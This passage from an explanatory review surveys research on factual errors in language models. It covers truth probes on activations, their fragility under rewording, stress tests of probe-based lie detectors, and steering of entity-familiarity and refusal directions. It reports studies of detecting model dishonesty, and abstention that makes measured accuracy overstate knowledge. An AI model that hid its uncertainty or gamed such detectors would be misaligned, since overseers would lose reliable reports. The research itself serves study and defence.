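Subjects that appear often in training differ from rare ones in many other ways. More people write about them, so their facts appear in more varied wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording helps models retrieve facts. Highly cited papers also tend to be older and to belong to larger fields. A correlation between mentions and accuracy in natural text therefore probably reflects some of these differences as well as repetition. The experiments with invented people, whose details were random, are better evidence that frequency itself matters.

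A model's measured accuracy also depends on which questions the test includes. People ask more questions about famous subjects, so the training data are more likely to contain those questions and their answers. A test made up mostly of these questions will make a model look more accurate than PopQA does, since most of PopQA's questions concern rare facts. But questions about famous people can also concern much finer details that few documents give, such as the date of one of Einstein's lectures.

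Abstention can also hide the effect of frequency. In one of Giordano and Razniewski's tests, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Its precision on people was 69.1%, but its recall was 13.5%. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model abstained deliberately, perhaps because of safety training. If a model mostly declines to describe the people it knows least about, the accuracy of its remaining statements will overstate how well it knows rare people.

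How much a model answers can depend on its reasoning setting. At the low setting, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 random subjects and stated about 11 facts per subject. At the high setting, it returned nothing for 15 and stated about 23 facts per subject. Recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. The sources contradicted about 5% of its statements at both settings, so the number of contradicted statements per subject roughly doubled. Both runs used the same subjects, which had appeared equally often in the training data, so the extra errors came from the model stating more facts.

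## Whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones

Error counts measure how often a model is wrong, but not whether its activations differ when it is wrong. If they do, the activations could indicate that "Oldquist was born in Norwich" is false even though the model writes it, as in the read-out explanation. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such a difference by training probes on models' activations for true and false statements.

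### Building a truth probe

The researcher first collects equal numbers of clearly true and clearly false statements. For each statement, the researcher records the model's activations at the last token, usually the full stop, because that is the only position where the model has processed the whole sentence. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers at that position. The researcher chooses one layer or tries them all.

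A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this version:

$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. A weighted sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the probe changes only w, not the language model. The weights define a *truth direction* in the space of activations, and true statements lie further along it than false ones.

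The last step is to test the probe on topics it has not seen, because wording alone can reveal which statements within a topic are true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the text of published test statements, without any language model's activations. On statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the classifiers were right 97% to 99% of the time, presumably because a sentence that begins with a high number and continues "is larger than" is usually true.

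The training loss has no term for truth, but Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that truth helps a model predict what comes next, which would give a probe something to find. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while a text that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to other planets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) builds a similar idea into an artificial training set, where each example makes two statements that are either both true or both false. A model that detects that the first statement is false can lower its loss on the second.

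### What the first probes found

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a probe without any labels. They gave a model each yes-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, so the probe's probabilities for them, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1. Training minimizes

$$\big[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

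The first term of the loss penalizes inconsistent probabilities, and the second penalizes uncertain ones. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 for both is consistent but gives a loss of 0.25. The researchers also subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe could not just detect the final word.

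Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The wrongly answered questions hardly affected the answers of most of the other models.

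This is modest evidence of hidden knowledge. Several datasets consisted of questions about whether a review was positive or what a text was about, which test classification more than knowledge of facts. The method also doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers scored it both ways and kept the better result. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method also assumes truth is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

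Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to classify labelled statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They wrote 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for the other. For the first model, it ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. The same kind of network scored 54% with activations from BERT, and asking the language model directly, with examples, scored at most 57% on any topic.

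Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes fail on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the probes might detect something merely correlated with truth, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). In work first released in 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported a linear truth direction that carried over from one dataset to another. Garg's text-only classifiers, when trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, were right 49% of the time, which is chance. The published probes reached 97%, so wording can't explain their accuracy.

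Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied a slightly different property, the correctness of models' own answers. Their probes could predict whether an answer was wrong and what type of error it contained. They concluded that models represent truthfulness through "multiple mechanisms, each corresponding to different notions of truth" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Study finds LLMs can identify their own mistakes*). This is weaker than the claim that models have a single truth direction, and it would explain why a probe might work on some tasks and fail on others.

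### Transfer to negation, logic and questions

The most favourable evidence for a general truth direction comes from *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025). For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with the 70B model trained to follow instructions. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the language models rather than the probes.

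They also checked that the probes were not creating the separation themselves. On statements about animals, probes of a Llama 3.1 8B network with random weights scored an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on question-and-answer pairs from TriviaQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Including wrong answers among the examples in the MMLU prompt made almost no difference. But the logic tests counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even if the probe did only slightly better than chance.

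In a practical test, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and discarded those that the probe rated as probably false. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%. Based on these figures, the probe was useful but missed most errors, removing about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

A truth direction with a very high AUROC can still mislabel many statements. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 on new statements across 15 models. At a threshold that mislabelled only 1% of one class, it correctly labelled a median of 50% of the other.

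Probe performance also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that probes of Llama 3.1 8B separated plain statements about cities almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. On negated statements, probes of the fourth to tenth layers had an AUROC close to zero, meaning that they ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if the early layers represented whether a city and a country go together but did not yet account for the word "not". The problem disappeared by the middle layers. Bao and colleagues used the twelfth layer of this model, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals about equally strong, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures on negation.

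Even in later layers, probes trained on single facts failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Probes also did poorly on multi-step arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, but their results suggest that truth directions are most reliable for simple recall of facts such as a birthplace.

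### Unfamiliar wording

The statements in these tests are mostly short and plainly worded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined how strange wording affects the separation. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's True-False statements, MMLU, OpenBookQA, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. For the last three, they paired each question with a right or wrong answer. They used a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), which prompts the model to say whether a statement is correct and measures the probability of each reply.

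They then altered the statements in five ways:

- one to five random typos
- stray punctuation, as often as every five characters
- negation, with the label reversed
- the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French or Spanish

Haller and colleagues used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was. For OLMo, whose training data are public, they confirmed that text with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in those data (a correlation of −0.69). They then fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity, so a more negative slope means that AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises.

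On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. As the wording became less familiar, AUROC fell with a slope of −0.64 for P(True) and −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes. The neural-network probe gave these slopes for four of the models:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
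| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

The decline was widespread, but several of the Gemma slopes are too close to zero to distinguish from no change. A flat slope doesn't always indicate robustness. Llama 3.2 1B had little room to fall because its AUROC started at only 0.59, so the researchers left it out of their comparison of model sizes. The steep decline in the 70B model is more surprising, and it appeared with both probes. On True-False, however, P(True) declined more slowly in the 70B model than in the 8B model.

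On True-False, altering statements with typos, punctuation or Yoda's word order lowered AUROC roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered it sharply even though perplexity hardly changed. Negation did not reduce the performance of the two trained probes, but it lowered the score of P(True).

The decline also appeared on questions the model could answer. The neural-network probe's AUROC started higher on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in a standard test than on all the questions, but it fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53. Even when a model answers a normally worded question correctly, its activations may not separate true from false when the wording changes.

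The most familiar topics did not hold up best either. Separation for US history fell quickly (−1.80) despite low perplexity, while separation for electrical engineering barely fell (−0.20) despite high perplexity. Haller and colleagues conclude that how well the training data cover a topic does not explain its robustness, and that more data may not be enough to fix the problem. This part of the evidence is weaker because the electrical engineering probe started at only 0.64 and the US history questions were more than ten times as long. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many different wordings of each fact appeared in training, which is what helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models retrieve facts. The result is evidence against a simple link between familiarity and robustness, but it does not contradict the learning explanation's main claim about rare facts.

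### Trouble reading or missing knowledge

In most earlier tests of generalization, researchers trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another. A probe could fail merely because the information had moved to a different direction in the activations. Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe for each altered version of the statements, so the probe tested on text full of typos had also been trained on such text. This design explains why negation reduced probe performance so little in their experiment but so much in Levinstein and Herrmann's. It also makes the remaining losses in performance stronger evidence that the activations themselves had changed.

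However, the researchers chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process a garbled sentence, its activations might clearly separate true statements from false ones only in a later layer than the one probed.

A more basic objection is that the alterations may have stopped the models from reading the statements properly, which wouldn't mean they had lost the relevant knowledge. Garg demonstrates the general problem in small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. When the studies became noisier, the best score possible from the input fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe still recovered about the same share of the available information, 78% before and 82% after, so its lower score doesn't by itself indicate damage to the model's internal representation.

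Heavy punctuation and typos in names could have a similar effect on factual statements. The objection is less convincing for Yoda's word order, which keeps all the words, and for translation, which should keep the meaning. Even there, a model may parse unusual sentences badly or handle French less well than English, and the machine translations may contain mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that the truth signal depends on wording, but it doesn't show that the facts behind it are missing or poorly stored. Researchers could separate the two by having the model rewrite each garbled sentence correctly, then testing only the sentences it could repair.

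Tests that reword questions suggest that models sometimes fail to retrieve knowledge they have. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that, in some cases, at least one rephrasing produced a correct answer to an additional 30% of questions that the model had missed in their original form. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since a model gets several attempts. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction that separated honest from dishonest models almost perfectly on the original questions had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. But the test used a fixed direction in models fine-tuned on wrong answers, so it is stronger evidence that the direction is fragile than that the models' knowledge is.

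### Cues that go along with truth

A probe can also work well on its test set by detecting something that usually accompanies truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), tested whether eight earlier probes relied on such cues. The researchers had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept questions that the assistant got right and the role-playing model got wrong, which gave 8,916 answers in all.

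Most probes separated these true and false answers well, but they could have done so from the instructions alone, since every false answer followed an instruction to play a role. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role instruction. They also built three tests in which a misleading cue favoured the false answer:

- *Likelihood:* the prompt contained examples that rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer the more probable continuation.
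- *Role's belief:* the model played a character who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance:* the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right one did not. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply was either "[11]" or "(13)".

The table gives the AUROC of the new probe and four of the earlier ones on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more truthful than the true ones.

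| Training material for the probe | Different instructions | Same role instruction | Likelihood | Role's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
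| Chat statements plus forced wrong answers (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probes trained on simple statements did well on the likelihood test, so they were not just measuring how probable the text was. On the compliance test, every earlier probe except one scored below 0.5, and that one got everything backwards on the belief test. A probe that partly measures compliance might rate a full, invented biography of Oldquist as more truthful than "I have no information about her," because only the biography does what the user asked.

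Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on extra examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer, which broke the link between truth and compliance. Its perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training to remove those cues. Its scores on the role-playing answers, above 0.90 on all three models, are more impressive. Other cues probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role instruction.

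Lie detection also differs from hallucination detection. The stress test includes only questions that the assistant reliably answers correctly, so every false answer contradicts one it knows. Azaria and Mitchell likewise aimed to use facts from the model's training data. When a model makes up a birthplace for someone it has never read about, it has no stored fact to compare with its answer. A truth probe's success on familiar facts about Paris and France is therefore only weak evidence that it would detect an invented birthplace, such as Norwich for Oldquist.

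### Information that the model may not use

A probe is a separate program with its own weights, so even if it detects only truth, the model's later layers might not use that information. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark ran this test on the directions they found, which Bao and colleagues describe as highly causal. Bao and colleagues did not run it on their own probes and acknowledge that the causal role of the directions those probes found is unclear.

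A model that uses information about whether statements are true will not necessarily be truthful. Pages with one error often contain others, so a text predictor can use a sign of falsehood to predict more falsehoods. Burns and colleagues expected this effect when they put wrong answers in the prompt. A model whose answers got worse might have detected the errors and continued the pattern.

Sometimes the right answer seems to be present in a model but doesn't affect its output. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), researchers gave Minerva-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, 125 prompts that asserted falsehoods about 25 facts. The model answered wrongly 29 times, and in 25 of those cases the researchers could still read the true answer from its intermediate layers. This supports the read-out explanation for facts a model has learned, although the sample is small and covers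 only one model.

Timing may partly explain why a model writes false statements even when its activations distinguish them from true ones. Azaria and Mitchell note that a model has to continue from whatever it has already written. If it begins "Tiztoutine has a population of" and has never learned the figure, it must guess a number. The usual truth probe reads the activations at the end of a sentence, after the model has written its guess. A sign that "Oldquist was born in Norwich" is false could prompt a correction in the next sentence, but it could prevent the error only if it were available before the model wrote "Norwich".

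## Whether models detect that an entity is unfamiliar, and what they do with the signal

When a model completes "Maren Oldquist was born in", it processes the name before it generates a town, so a signal that the name is unfamiliar could be available in time to prevent a guess. This signal would also be simpler than a truth signal, because it concerns the entity and not any particular answer. Researchers have found such signals in several families of models and altered them to see whether the answers change.

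### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Google's Gemma 2 models with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Because its training penalizes using many directions at once, a single direction often ends up standing for one recognisable feature of the text. In symbols,

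$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where x is the list of activations at one token, d_j is a direction in the dictionary, a_j is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Most of the a_j are zero for any given token.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the names in between. They looked for directions that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They ranked each direction by its worst score across the four kinds of entity to find ones that worked for all of them.

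The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity directions were also more active on 283 real songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, so they don't only detect names that look made up.

To test whether a direction matters, the researchers *steered* the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs:

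$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-entity direction added, the model refused slightly less often and invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to describe. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

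The steering was about twice the usual size of the activations. Steering that strong can show that a direction is able to change the answer, but not how much it normally does. A second test is more informative about the direction's normal effect. The researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

For Gemma, the researchers used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on the base model, yet the directions they found controlled refusals in the chat model. The signal therefore seems to arise from learning to predict text, and post-training can connect it to a refusal. The signal also affects recall. In later layers, certain attention heads carry facts about a name to the position where the answer begins, and adding the unknown-entity direction made these heads attend less to the name.

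### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism. The model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when it was continuing plain text, but when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. Researchers traced which internal features contributed to the first word of that apology.

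Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress it, so the model can answer "Basketball" when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for an unfamiliar name, Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they inhibited the matching features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical".

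In this circuit, the model answers if anything about the name is familiar, which can happen even when it lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that Karpathy did not write. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly inhibiting them made the model refuse. For a less famous researcher, it had refused without any intervention. The model may therefore be less likely to invent a birthplace for an obscure botanist like Oldquist than for a famous one whose birthplace few sources mention.

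This account is based on a few prompts, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features alone also did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The traced circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

### Why some models answer anyway

The first version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), posted in March, argues from the geometry of activations that models represent uncertainty in a form that hardly affects their output. Questions that a model can't answer produced activations spread over more dimensions than ordinary factual questions did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated number of dimensions was 11.8 for factual questions, 15.1 for questions that led to hallucinations and 18.1 for impossible ones. The text describes a two- to threefold difference, but the tabulated figures for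 three language models give ratios of only about 1.3 to 1.6.

Ruscio and Thompson gave two 3-billion-parameter models a probe that forced a refusal whenever it detected an uncertain question. Refusals rose from 0% to 100% in Llama and to 99.75% in Qwen. This is good evidence that a probe can detect the uncertainty. But the probe imposed the refusal from outside, so the test can't show why the model's own layers didn't produce one.

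The paper's control experiment weakens the claim that uncertainty is specially cut off from the output. It measured how much the predicted next word changed when the activations were pushed slightly along the direction that separates factual from uncertain questions. In Llama's late layers the score was 5.85, against 5.98 for a random direction of the same length. In Qwen's late layers it was 20.76, against 19.89 for a random direction. Larger pushes changed Llama's top choice more often than random ones did (66% against 43%), but in Qwen the rates were nearly the same (16% against 15%). For small changes, uncertainty seems to affect the output about as weakly as an arbitrary direction does.

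Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in the small Gemma 2 chat model. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Steering along the average difference between the two groups reduced refusals instead of increasing them. Amplifying an autoencoder feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

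That last result seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' success on the same small model, but the choice of layer may explain the difference. Ferrando and colleagues' directions separated names best from about layer 9 onwards, while Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22 of 26. Two of the attention heads that fetch facts about a name are in layers 18 and 20, so a change at layer 22 would come too late to affect them. The two teams also chose different features and strengths, and nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters.

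Galeone and colleagues then compared a direction for detecting invented entities with one for refusing. The two were about 83 degrees apart, so pushing the model along the detection direction moved it only slightly towards refusal. Tilting the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal worked better. Refusals rose from 13% to 60% on questions with plausible-sounding inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

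However, a small Llama model with a similar angle, about 78 degrees, refused every invented entity without any steering. So the angle doesn't determine whether a model will abstain, and Galeone and colleagues say it can't predict how easy a behaviour is to steer. The sets were small, with only 15 invented entities for Llama, and many of the names, such as "Norlandia", were obviously invented.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between models. It covers 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, along with 240 invented ones. A probe read each model's activations at the end of a question such as "Who is X?", before the model wrote anything. The table gives results for the largest model in each of four families. The refusal counts come from a subset of 320 names, with five answers for each.

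| Model | AUROC, real against invented names | Refusals about real names | Refusals about invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

A classifier that used only the names' spelling scored up to 0.79, so spelling may account for part of these scores. Even so, the signal was about as clear in the three models that never refused as in the one that did. Qwen3 never declined to answer, although it gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of the 240 real names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports the same split in another group of models, where some often refused questions about little-known names and others always wrote a confident biography.

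In Gemma 4, the signal can control refusals. Brzezinka steered the model along a familiarity direction while it answered questions about athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent false biographies instead. Steering by the same amount in random directions only garbled the text. Brzezinka tested the same athletes used to define the direction, 42 in each group, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new names.

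Gemma 4's refusals also depended on the kind of question. It refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people in the three professions, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and Brzezinka interprets it as a policy of caution about biographies.

More training text can improve the signal without changing what a model does with it. PLLuM 12B's developers made it by training an older model further on Polish text. The extra training raised the correlation between the familiarity score and Wikipedia page views from 0.10 to 0.28, but the model still never refused. Together with the differences between families, this suggests that abstaining depends mainly on post-training. However, Brzezinka did not compare the families' post-training methods, so it is still unclear why one family uses the signal and another does not.

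### Errors that come from familiar associations

Recognising an entity's name is different from recalling a fact about the entity, and recalling something is different from knowing it is true. A model might recognise Barack Obama and recall that he is strongly linked with Chicago. "Chicago" is the right answer if the question is where he worked as a community organiser, but the wrong one if it is where he was born. In both cases the name is familiar and the model draws on something it has learned.

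Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether a model's activations differ between these two cases. They turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 prompts of the form "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject's name.

To measure this, they blocked the attention that later tokens pay to the name and compared the model's predictions before and after. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

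$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose "Chicago" and "Honolulu" are the only options. If blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. If the probability falls only to 0.8, the divergence is 0.01. The researchers called an error *associated* if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. An unassociated error is one the model might have made about almost anyone, such as placing an unknown Brenda Johnston in Portland.

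Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's figures were similar. In Llama, the mix depended heavily on how popular the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the least popular group and 29% in the most popular, so most errors were unassociated even for famous subjects.

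When Llama made unassociated errors, its activations at the end of different prompts were more alike than when it answered correctly or made associated errors. By layer 25 of 32, their average similarity was about 0.5 for unassociated errors and about 0.2 for the other two groups, on a scale where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how little information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt in an unassociated error, which leaves mostly the sentence template.

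The next step was to train detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows their AUROC.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
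| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views, which are not part of the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as probes on Llama's activations did, so much of what these probes pick up could be the popularity of the subject. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were no better than guessing, and the best probe was only modestly better. If the model produces associated errors the same way it produces correct answers, the brittle truth probes of the previous section would have the same difficulty with them.

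Training a model to refuse had a similar limit. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 refusals, where the refusals replaced either unassociated or associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but it refused prompts that had led to associated errors (28%) about as often as those it had answered correctly (29.5%). The model trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind and 23.5% of the unassociated ones.

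The sorting method makes some of this similarity inevitable. Errors are classed as associated when the name influences the answer as strongly as it does in a typical correct answer, so attention to the name should not distinguish the two well. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that disrupting the activations at the name or at the last token affected correct answers and associated errors alike. This evidence helps but is not fully independent, because information about the name reaches the last token through attention.

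The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because many correct answers fall below the average for correct answers. And a name can influence an answer even when the model has stored no facts about the person. A model might place an unknown Giuseppe in Rome because the name is Italian, and the blocking test could count this as an associated error. It is better to treat the two groups as the ends of a scale than as separate kinds of mistake.

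### Which errors the read-out explanation covers

The read-out explanation works best for names like Oldquist's. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 had a usable signal that a name was unfamiliar before they began to answer, but they answered anyway. About 84% of Llama's errors in the Wikidata test were unassociated, so a large share of errors on short factual prompts may be detectable in this way. The share is probably lower in everyday use, since people ask more often about well-known subjects.

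To detect that it lacks a fact about a familiar name, a model would need a signal about the fact itself. In Brzezinka's study, the Bielik probe scored 0.93 at telling real names from invented ones but 0.76 at predicting which real names the model would get wrong. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more specific signal in an earlier Gemma chat model. They looked at the end of the question, and only in cases where the model had answered. The best direction scored 0.73 at separating right answers from wrong ones. It was also active on ordinary text about things that were undisclosed or undecided, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The signal is real but fairly weak, so a model that refused whenever the direction was active would also withhold many correct answers.

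When a model answers a question wrongly, its layers sometimes still carry information about the right answer. In an October revision of their study, Ruscio and Thompson asked eight models 500 PopQA questions and tried to read the first token of the right answer from the middle and later layers. They counted the token as readable if it scored higher than wrong answers of the same type. Each of three reading methods succeeded on 23% to 43% of the questions a model had got wrong, but all three succeeded on only 10% to 16%. A version of one method trained on random labels succeeded 14 to 21 percentage points less often, so the result isn't just a product of the method.

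The researchers then raised the final layer's support for the right first token to the level typical of correct answers. In most of the models, this ranked the right token first in most failures. But most of the full answers were still wrong, and the failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the others. Poor read-out of stored facts therefore plausibly causes some of these models' errors, but probably only a minority.

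Associated errors are the hardest for the read-out explanation to account for. If a model produces "Obama was born in Chicago" in much the same way as a correct answer, it may have hardly any sign of ignorance to use. The learning explanation accounts for such errors more easily, because frequent associations can displace the right answer. Cheang and colleagues conclude that detecting these errors will require evidence from outside the model, such as a search or a separate fact-checker.

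## Confidence in specific and generic claims

A model with low confidence in a specific claim can make a more general one instead of guessing or refusing to answer. For example, it may have low confidence about which town Oldquist was born in but fairly high confidence that she was born in England.

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation expect one another to be as informative as the situation requires (the maxim of quantity) and to assert only what they know (the maxim of quality). A cooperative speaker who lacks a detail can't fully satisfy both, so they say something more general. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) apply this idea to language models and call the move a Gricean retreat. In their example, someone who knows little about Allan Peiper can still call him an Australian, a cyclist or just a person.

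### When a less specific answer is better

How far a speaker should retreat depends on the chance of being right and the cost of being wrong. Suppose a model's best guess at Oldquist's town of birth has a 0.3 chance of being right, its guess at the country 0.7, and its guess at the continent 0.97. A correct town is worth 10 points to the reader, a correct country 4, and a correct continent 1. If p is the chance of being right, v the value of a right answer and c the cost of a wrong one, an answer is worth on average

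$$p\,v - (1-p)\,c$$

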